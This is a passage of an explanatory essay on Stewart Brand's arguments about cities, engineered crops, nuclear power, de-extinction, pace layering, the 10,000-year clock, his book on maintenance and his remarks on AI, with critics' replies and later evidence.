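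### Cities and crops

Brand's case for cities began with birth rates. Families have fewer children when they move from farms to towns, where children are expensive and less useful for work. He noted that world population growth had peaked at 2 per cent a year in 1968, the year of Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. City people also travel less and share walls, which saves energy. More than half of humanity lived on about 2.8 per cent of the ice-free land. Brand thought 3 per cent might be enough when 70 or 80 per cent of people were urban, and that forest and wildlife would return to the abandoned farms. He accepted that newcomers to cities often live in slums, but thought slums gave them work and a way out of rural poverty.

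The fall in birth rates is well established. The land figure understates how much land a city uses, because it covers only the ground under the city, not the farms, mines and forests that supply it. People who move to the city also tend to earn more and then consume more.

Brand, who had a biology degree, was never very worried about genetic engineering. He argued that microbes swap genes between species all the time, so moving one on purpose is not unnatural. Crops that make their own insecticide need less spraying, and crops that tolerate weedkiller let farmers control weeds without ploughing, which protects the soil. Higher yields also mean less land has to be farmed. He accused European campaigners of frightening African governments away from the technology, called starvation "a direct result", and concluded that "Environmentalists have sinned."

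In *Afterword* (2010), Brand added a long study by the National Academy of Sciences, which found lower costs and real environmental gains on American farms. He also described how, while activists in India campaigned against Monsanto's insect-resistant cotton, farmers took seeds that had escaped from test plots and bred their own varieties. By 2005 they were growing these varieties on an estimated 2.5 million hectares, twice the area planted with the official seed.

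The claim that the crops are safe has held up well, but some of the other claims have not. Many weeds evolved resistance to the main weedkiller, glyphosate, and farmers went back to spraying older chemicals alongside it. A 2016 National Academies review found no evidence that engineered crops had made American yields rise faster. Brand's charge about starvation is the weakest, because hunger in Africa has much to do with war, roads, credit and fertiliser, and he gave no estimate of how many deaths the missing seeds had caused.

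### Nuclear power and its critics

Brand's argument for nuclear power started with baseload, the minimum electricity a city needs day and night. He thought that only fossil fuels, dams and reactors could provide it, because the wind drops, the sun sets and nobody had a cheap way to store enough power. He was also concerned about land use. By his figures, a one-gigawatt reactor takes up a third of a square mile, while a solar array of the same capacity needs more than 50 square miles and a wind farm more than 200. He feared that solar developers would bulldoze the Californian desert.

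Brand thought it absurd to plan for nuclear waste 10,000 years ahead as if people then would be just like us. He preferred to leave the waste in dry casks for a century or more while engineers worked out what to do with it. He justified this to Reason with the principle of keeping options open, which he had put to Berry in 1976.

Lovins, who ran the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, replied on publication day in *Four Nuclear Myths* (Lovins, 2009). He pointed out that no power station runs all the time. Between 2003 and 2007, American reactors were out of action 10.6 per cent of the time and coal plants 12.3 per cent. Only the grid as a whole has to be reliable, and it can combine wind farms in different places with solar, hydropower and other sources. Nuclear stations can also fail together. In the blackout of August 2003, nine American reactors in good working order shut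 down, and over the next three days they produced less than 3 per cent of their normal output.

Lovins also disputed Brand's land figures. The Department of Energy put a typical nuclear site at seven square miles, including the restricted zone around it but not the uranium mines. That was 21 times Brand's figure. The Stanford engineer Mark Jacobson told MIT Technology Review that Brand had confused the land turbines occupy with the space between them, which farmers can still use. Brand had, however, acknowledged that cattle could graze there.

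But Lovins's main argument was about cost. He calculated that a dollar spent on efficiency, small renewables and plants that produce heat and power together would save 2 to 20 times as much carbon as a dollar spent on new reactors, which would also take much longer to build. The estimate depends heavily on which alternative one picks, but even the low end would make reactors a poor way to fight climate change.

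Brand hardly answered Lovins. In the afterword he thanked him for catching a misspelled name and two misused technical terms, and said the chapter had already dealt with the rest, though it had not covered the cost comparison in any detail. He sent readers to a rebuttal, *Amory Lovins vs. Stewart Brand* (2009), on NEI Nuclear Notes, the blog of the nuclear industry's trade association. He was more willing to correct himself on other subjects. He dropped his opposition to capturing carbon from coal plants after a dinner with the physicist David MacKay, and Elon Musk talked him out of supporting the collection of solar power in orbit.

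In 2010 Brand believed a nuclear revival was under way and told *Reason* that Sweden, Germany and Italy were changing course. After the Fukushima accident in Japan the following year, Italian voters rejected new reactors, and Germany has since closed all of its own. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* puts nuclear power's share of the world's electricity at 9 per cent, down from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. RenewEconomy counts 404 working reactors at the start of 2026, down from 438 in 2002.

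Nuclear output is still growing slightly, and reached a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). But The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* reports that the world added 4.4 gigawatts of nuclear capacity that year and an estimated 793 gigawatts of solar and wind. Comparing capacity overstates the advantage of renewables, because reactors run at about 84 per cent of capacity, more than solar panels and wind turbines do. Even if the new panels and turbines average only 20 per cent, they will produce more than 40 times as much electricity as the new reactors.

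Lovins was right about which technology would grow. Brand told The New York Times (2022) that solar power and batteries had improved faster than he expected, but that he still considered nuclear power necessary. He may turn out to be right about the last stage of replacing fossil fuels, since the hardest step is keeping a grid running through long dark, windless spells. His ten-year forecast about environmentalists was more clearly wrong, since Greenpeace and the Sierra Club still opposed new reactors in 2015, as they do now.

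### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate. Brand's main example came from Mount Pinatubo, the Philippine volcano that threw sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the Earth for a year or two. He suggested that aircraft could do the same over the Arctic, where thawing ground might release large amounts of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. He also claimed that only five or six countries would have to agree, which is doubtful. In climate models, cooling one end of the planet can shift the tropical rains, so farmers in India and West Africa would have a stake in the decision too.

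In 2009 Brand wanted to hand such ideas to engineers and "try some stuff". He was more careful a year later, after attending a conference on the subject at Asilomar in California. He reported approvingly on rules that called for open research, independent assessment and public control before anyone deployed anything.

In 2015 Brand and seventeen other writers and scholars signed *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, which argues that people should farm, settle and produce energy more intensively to leave more land to nature. Brand had taken roughly the same position in his book, and a small movement now shared it.

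### Revive & Restore and the black-footed ferret

In 2012 Brand and the entrepreneur Ryan Phelan founded Revive & Restore, which began as a project of the Long Now Foundation. It applies biotechnology to conservation in two ways. De-extinction uses genetics or breeding to produce living substitutes for an extinct species. Genetic rescue restores lost genetic diversity to a species that still exists, and has been much more successful so far.

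The black-footed ferret seemed to have died out in the 1970s, until a small population turned up in Wyoming in 1981. Every ferret in the breeding programme descended from seven animals. Such inbreeding makes each animal more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene and leaves the population less able to resist new diseases. A female named Willa died in 1988 and left no descendants in the programme, but the San Diego Zoo had frozen some of her cells.

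To clone Willa, technicians took an egg from a domestic ferret and removed its nucleus, which holds nearly all of its genes. They put one of Willa's cells in its place, and a pulse of electricity fused the two and started the egg dividing. A domestic ferret then carried the embryo to term. The kit was Willa's genetic twin except for a little DNA outside the nucleus, which came from the egg. Only mothers pass that DNA on, so breeders can get rid of it by mating a clone's sons with ordinary black-footed females.

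The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020. She never bred because she developed a uterine condition and vets had to remove her womb and ovaries, according to WyoFile's *Cloning of endangered ferrets moving fast, making history*. Two more clones, Noreen and Antonia, followed in 2023. Antonia had three kits in June 2024, two of which survived, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cloned Ferret Has Given Birth for the First Time in History*. In summer 2025, Antonia, Noreen and Antonia's offspring produced four more litters, totaling twelve kits.

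Revive & Restore's *Five Years Later* counts 15 living ferrets with Willa's genes, which makes her the eighth founder of the breeding population. This matches the other records, which include Antonia, her two older offspring and the twelve new kits. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen are not counted because they have died.

This is an achievement, but a limited one. Just over 300 black-footed ferrets live in the wild, and the ferrets with Willa's genes were all in captivity. Disease and the loss of prairie caused the decline, and cloning doesn't solve either problem. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins* (2025) states that cloning does not replace restoring habitat, managing disease and releasing animals.

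### Passenger pigeons, mammoths and Colossal

Nobody can clone passenger pigeons this way. Billions of them once lived in North America, but hunters wiped them out in the wild, and the last one died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Museum skins contain only fragments of DNA, not living cells, and a bird's large, yolky egg makes its nucleus very hard to replace.

Revive & Restore therefore planned to edit the genome of a living relative, the band-tailed pigeon. Researchers piece together the extinct bird's DNA, compare it with the relative's, and decide which differences gave the extinct bird its traits. They make those changes in cells that will become sperm and eggs, then inject the cells into a developing chick. The chick grows up looking ordinary, but some of its young should carry the edits. Willa's clone has her whole set of nuclear genes, while such a bird would have only the changes researchers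 chose to make.

The revived pigeon would be a substitute for the extinct one, as critics of de-extinction say. Ben Novak, the project's lead scientist, agrees but says the birds should be judged by their ecological role. The original flocks broke branches, which opened the forest to light and allowed new growth. But it would probably take an enormous flock to do that, and young birds would have no elders to learn from. The project is still at the research stage.

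A company now runs the mammoth project. Revive & Restore supported early work by the Harvard geneticist George Church, who founded Colossal Biosciences with the entrepreneur Ben Lamm in 2021. Colossal is editing the cells of Asian elephants and hopes for a first calf in 2028. In April 2025 it presented three white pups as dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had edited the DNA of grey wolves and cloned the edited cells, and its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later described the animals as grey wolves with 20 edits. The pups did not come from Revive & Restore's work, but the group is now connected to Colossal through ViaGen, the firm that cloned the ferrets, which Colossal bought in late 2025.

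Conservationists also worry about money. In 2017 the ecologist Joseph Bennett and his colleagues estimated the cost of conserving five revived species in New South Wales, and found that the same sum could protect more than eight times as many living ones. This is an argument against de-extinction where it draws on a conservation budget. It is a weaker argument against Colossal, whose investors would probably not have spent their hundreds of millions on protecting living species. It hardly applies to Willa's clones, which are part of a recovery programme for a living species.

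Revive & Restore responded to concerns about unintended consequences in 2021 with an "Intended Consequences" campaign, which asked conservationists to decide what future they wanted and work towards it. Berry had warned Brand in 1976 that large technical solutions create problems nobody can foresee. Reviving species may already have created a political one, because people who believe that scientists can bring species back may care less about losing them. After the dire wolf announcement, the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, praised innovation over regulation and suggested that people upset about losing a species could now call Colossal. His department includes the Fish and Wildlife Service, which insists that cloning cannot replace habitat.

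## What has Brand built and argued for at the Long Now Foundation and in his books on upkeep?

### From buildings to civilisations

Brand's stay at the MIT Media Lab, the subject of his 1987 book, gave him material for his next one, *How Buildings Learn* (1994). The lab had just moved into an expensive new building by the architect I. M. Pei. Its researchers always needed new cable, but running it through the concrete interior walls took jackhammers. In the book, Brand complained that architects design for opening-day photographs and forget the people who will spend decades altering the building.

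Brand based his explanation on the work of the British architect Frank Duffy, who held that there is no such thing as a building, only layers of parts that last for different lengths of time. Duffy counted four layers, and Brand expanded these to six. He called them shearing layers because they slip past one another as they change.

| Layer | What it includes | Typical life |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The plot and its surroundings | Outlasts the building |
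| Structure | Foundations and load-bearing frame | 30 to 300 years |
| Skin | Outer surfaces | About 20 years |
| Services | Wiring, plumbing, heating, lifts | 7 to 15 years |
| Space plan | Inner walls, ceilings, doors | 3 years in a busy office, 30 in a quiet house |
| Stuff | Furniture and appliances | Days to months |

A builder who embeds a fast-changing layer of a building in a slow-changing one makes every later change expensive, as at MIT's Media Lab. Brand preferred MIT's Building 20, a plain wooden structure. MIT put it up in 1943 for wartime radar research and expected to pull it down soon afterwards, but kept it until 1998. Researchers could get at the exposed pipes and wires, and nobody minded if they knocked out a wall. Jerrold Zacharias removed two floors to make room for an atomic clock.

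The rule that people should be able to reach short-lived parts without breaking long-lived ones doesn't depend on Building 20's reputation for discoveries, which owes a lot to the people MIT put there. A wooden shed like Building 20 would also hardly suit a hospital.

Brand then applied the idea to whole civilisations. He sketched a diagram in 1996 after talking to Brian Eno, and published the model in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999). Its six "pace layers", from fastest to slowest, are fashion and art, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Brand's Long Now Foundation essay *Pace Layering* (2025) illustrates the principle with a conifer forest. A needle changes within a year, a tree's crown over several years, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries and the forest over a thousand years. The small parts respond quickly to a shock, so the large ones can usually carry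 on as before.

In a society, the fast layers try things out and the slow layers keep what works. Artists try hundreds of ideas, companies sell the few that catch on, and occasionally one of them changes a law or a custom. The slow layers also set limits, as when a government stops a fishing fleet from taking more than the sea can replace. "Fast gets all our attention, slow has all the power," Brand writes. He thinks disaster follows when one layer forces its pace on another. He argues that the French and Russian revolutions were catastrophic because they changed governance suddenly, and that the Soviet state later failed because it imposed five-year plans on commerce and art and ignored the limits set by culture and nature.

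However, the layers don't always change in the order Brand gives, in which culture moves more slowly than governance. Support for same-sex marriage among Americans, a matter of culture, rose from about a quarter in 1996 to about 70 per cent 25 years later, while the text of the US Constitution, which belongs to governance, has not changed since 1992. If Brand replied that opinion polls measure fashion and that culture lies deeper, he would be sorting things into layers by how fast they turned out to change, and no example could count against the model. The model is still useful as a prompt to ask how fast a particular thing ought to change.

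### A clock for 10,000 years

Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, came up with the clock in the book's title. His 1995 proposal, the Long Now Foundation's *Millennium Clock*, describes a clock that ticks once a year, with a hand that moves once a century and a cuckoo that comes out every thousand years. In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock*, he recalls naively planning to build it himself until Brand pointed out that it would need an organisation. The two men started the Long Now Foundation in 1996, and Eno supplied the name. They chose 10,000 years because civilisation is roughly that old, so the clock would cover a future as long as civilisation's past.

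A prototype of the Clock of the Long Now, about eight feet tall, struck twice at midnight on 31 December 1999. It now stands in the Science Museum in London. Kevin Kelly admits in *Clock in the Mountain* that at times nobody has wound it there.

The foundation bought a mountain site in Nevada for the full-sized clock, but Amazon founder Jeff Bezos offered a mountain he owned in west Texas and reportedly put up $42 million. The builders began the Texas clock as practice for the Nevada one, but it became the real one when they saw how difficult the work was. Hillis says that excavating the mountain cost more than the clock itself, partly because the builders had to invent a robot to cut a spiral staircase into the rock. The foundation has spent none of its own money on construction and will not own the clock.

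The temperature difference between day and night powers the clock's timekeeping. Sunlight enters through a sapphire window at the summit and heats a chamber of air, which expands and moves a graphite cylinder. That movement keeps a titanium pendulum swinging far below, with a period of ten seconds. The clock can store enough energy to last for decades if volcanic dust blocks the sun.

Hillis combined a pendulum, which is dependable but slowly drifts, with the sun, which is accurate but often behind clouds. A beam of sunlight shines down the shaft and heats a trigger that sets the clock to true solar time. In Kelly's older account, this happens at noon on every sunny day, but Hillis wrote in 2024 that it happens around the summer solstice.

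Visitors have to supply the energy for everything else. The dials show the date of the last visit until somebody winds them forward. To drive the chimes, two or three people can push a capstan round to lift a 10,000-pound stack of stone discs. Twenty wheels, each eight feet across, set the order in which ten bells ring, with the aim of never repeating a melody. Ten bells can ring in 3,628,800 orders, enough for about 9,935 years at one a day, just short of the 10,000-year target.

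The clock has been close to completion for some time. In 2018 the foundation's director expected about another year of installation and a year of testing, according to GeekWire's *10,000 Year Clock construction*. In February 2024 Hillis thought the clock would be fully working "in the next few years", and two years later Rose called it almost finished. Hillis doubts that it will ever be complete, because he designed it for later generations to alter. On the 10,000 Year Clock website, Bezos says the builders have carved five chambers for displays marking anniversaries of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. They will leave the last three for others to fill.

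Brand also launched the foundation's series of talks on long-term thinking in 2003, and more than 400 speakers have taken part, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Art & Science at the Nevada Bristlecone Preserve* (2026). On the foundation's Long Bets site, people stake money on predictions, and the proceeds go to the winner's chosen charity. In the best-known bet, Warren Buffett correctly predicted that an ordinary index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years.

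### A rich man's monument?

Critics became much harsher once Bezos was paying for the clock. Ialenti collects several of their attacks in *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond*. The philosopher Michelle Bastian argued in 2012 that the clock distracts from the pace Bezos has set at Amazon, with its one-click orders, rushed warehouse work and short-term labour. In 2018 the writer Anna Wiener saw it as luxury art from a generation that was leaving its successors a damaged environment and weaker institutions. In 2020 the political scientist David Karpf called it a monument to "a profound failure of the imagination", built by technology barons who were ignoring the climate crisis.

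Ialenti, an anthropologist who camped in Nevada with the foundation's members, thinks the critics exaggerate. He points out that *The Smurfs 2* cost $105 million, and that people still admire cathedrals and pyramids regardless of who paid for them. Bezos also pledged $10 billion to climate and conservation work in February 2020, weeks after Karpf's article, so paying for the clock has hardly kept him from supporting other causes. Bastian's objection is harder to answer, because the clock can give Bezos a reputation for long-term thinking while Amazon profits from hurry.

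Brand told Rose that the clock is "kind of a statue of responsibility", a companion to the Statue of Liberty. The comparison explains his aim but doesn't answer the clock's critics. There is little evidence that the clock makes anyone more responsible. Hillis says people often tell him it made them take 10,000 years seriously for the first time, but people who seek him out to discuss the clock are not a representative sample.

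The philosopher Graeme Forbes makes a different complaint in The Conversation's *Why a 10,000 year clock is being built under a mountain*, arguing that 10,000 years is too long for anybody to think about usefully. He writes that Corpus Christi College in Cambridge, which has existed since 1352, is old enough to remind its students to think in decades and centuries.

Hillis unintentionally supports Brand's argument for upkeep in his proposal. He praises the builders of New College, Oxford, for planting oaks in 1386 so that their successors could replace the dining hall's beams 500 years later. Brand told the same story in *How Buildings Learn*, but the college says it isn't true. The college did not own the woods that supplied the oak until 1441, and its foresters were growing a mixture of trees for general use. It had the beams because people had looked after a wood for four centuries, without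 anyone planning for that roof.

### Three sailors and two cars

Brand's latest book, *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One* (2026), is about looking after things. He uses "maintenance" to mean everything involved in keeping something going, including repair as well as prevention. He told EconTalk (2026) that he is a terrible maintainer, which he attributes to his optimism. Good maintainers expect trouble and look for problems such as oil leaks.

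The book opens with the Golden Globe race of 1968, in which nine men set out to sail round the world alone, without stopping or accepting help. Brand tells the stories of three of them. Robin Knox-Johnston had a slow boat that he knew well, and he dealt with problems as they arose. When he had no solder to mend a connection, he collected the tiny dots of solder inside spare light bulbs. He was the only one of the nine to finish, taking 312 days.

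Donald Crowhurst disliked maintenance and hoped for the best. He sailed a trimaran, a fast new kind of boat with three hulls, which had been built in a hurry. He soon realised that it would break up in the storms of the Southern Ocean, so he stayed in the Atlantic, went ashore secretly for repairs and radioed false positions to make it seem that he was circling the globe. When he saw that he would be found out, he apparently killed himself.

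Bernard Moitessier prepared for the worst. His steel boat was simple and very strong, with steps up the mast so he could reach the top in weather that would have kept Knox-Johnston on deck. He did the upkeep daily, and later told Brand that his rule was "new every day". When a collision with a ship bent his bowsprit, the spar at the front that helps hold up the mast, he made himself think for two days before touching it. He was likely to win the prize for the fastest time, but he was enjoying himself so much that he dropped out of the race and sailed on to Tahiti.

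Brand argues that the three men differed in how they maintained their boats, as well as in willpower. But they also differed in experience, money and state of mind, and Brand picked them because there were books by or about them. A fourth sailor, Nigel Tetley, nursed a damaged trimaran nearly all the way around the world. He believed Crowhurst's false position reports and thought he was about to lose, so he drove the boat too hard and it sank.

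The next chapter, on vehicles, compares two ways of making a reliable car. Workers at Rolls-Royce filed each part until it fitted its neighbours perfectly. The car rarely went wrong, but when it did, the owner had to send it back to the company. Henry Ford banned files from his assembly line, because a part filed to fit one car may not fit another. The Model T broke down often, but its owners could mend it with a part from any junkyard, and many converted theirs into tractors or boats. In twenty years Rolls-Royce made nearly 8,000 cars and Ford more than 15 million.

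Ford's method depended on interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers learned to make only because the War Department spent millions of dollars on the problem over 40 years. Brand said in Reason's *Stewart Brand on Fixing Stuff, Modern Environmentalism, and the Nuclear Future* that this history was probably the most anti-libertarian part of the book.

Brand thinks designers should explore both approaches, and he admires Tesla for a third, which is to have fewer parts that can fail. He told Rose that the company makes the underbody of its Model Y from two large aluminium castings instead of hundreds of pieces. But a big casting can be harder to repair after a crash than a set of small parts, so fewer people may be able to maintain such a car, even if it needs less maintenance.

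The book's military examples are less convincing. Brand says that Israel defeated Egypt in 1973 partly because its crews kept repairing their tanks, while the Egyptians abandoned theirs. Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, loved the book but said that when Israel called up its reservists after 7 October 2023, they found that much of the stored equipment had not been maintained. He thinks Israelis are bad at prevention and extraordinarily good at coping afterwards. Brand can find a role for maintenance in almost any famous story, but winning armies usually differ from losing ones in many other ways too.

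Rose reports that Brand plans thirteen instalments, on subjects from buildings and institutions to the human body and the planet. Brand posts draft sections online and invites comments. Part two will cover the tractor maker John Deere, whose founder was a blacksmith devoted to his customers. The company now uses software to stop farmers from repairing their own machines, and Brand doubts it will survive the century with that attitude.

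Brand also wants to write about roads, bridges and other infrastructure, but he has found little evidence. He asked Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in very large projects, what they cost to maintain, and Flyvbjerg said he could tell him nothing. The accounts combine maintenance with operating costs, so nobody can separate the two.

### What Brand says about AI

Brand expects AI to take over much of the maintenance of software. Programmers call this work toil, and they have long tried to write systems that detect coming failures and prevent them. He told EconTalk that AI should help a lot, but that people will also spend more of their lives "arguing with robots". People have a fair idea of what another person is thinking when they talk, but they have to guess with an AI because it "talks human, but it's not human". Brand uses Google's Gemini for research and calls it brilliant. When he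 wanted to know how people inside John Deere had argued over repairs, it directed him to Reddit, where current and former employees were discussing the company.

In April 2026, Ezra Klein said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that he had first seen a physical copy of the *Whole Earth Catalog* in OpenAI's offices, in 2021 or 2022. The Catalog was meant to help people understand how things work, but OpenAI's staff were telling him that they did not understand what went on at the centre of their systems. Klein asked Brand what he made of that.

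Brand replied that AI systems are "alien intelligences in a way", but that they are intelligible to the extent that their makers trained them on human communication. He accepted that their inner workings are much less intelligible, and expected the systems to move beyond human thought quite soon. His reply answers only part of the question, because people can talk to a machine without knowing why it does what it does. Earlier in the interview, Brand had said that really owning something means knowing how it works and how to diagnose its faults, a standard by which hardly anybody owns the AI they use.

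He then compared people to redwoods trying to communicate with a hummingbird, which may live in the tree but moves too fast for the tree to give it much attention. He said AI is adding new pace layers to the world. The comparison is less comforting than his original model, in which the slow layers hold the power. A government can restrain a fishing fleet because it can count the boats, but the redwood barely notices the bird. Brand's remedy was to rely on specialists who understand these systems deeply and can tell everyone else what is happening.

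Brand thinks people should judge a new technology by using it and trying to break it. He told EconTalk that the problems people imagine in advance are usually not the ones that occur. When Reason asked him for the strongest criticism of AI, he replied that he didn't think about that, but knew many people who would and trusted them to investigate. He expected them to prevent some failures and miss others, a few of them "pretty calamitous", after which society would negotiate. He also expected armies to weaponize AI quickly, and thought a taboo might follow, as one did with poison gas. In these interviews he took no position on how governments should regulate AI.

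Trial and error works well when people can survive their mistakes and learn from them, as they could with the early internet. It works less well for the calamities Brand himself expects. His advice on AI resembles Knox-Johnston's approach of dealing with whatever comes. But Moitessier could stay calm in a storm because he had imagined the worst before leaving port and built his boat to withstand it.
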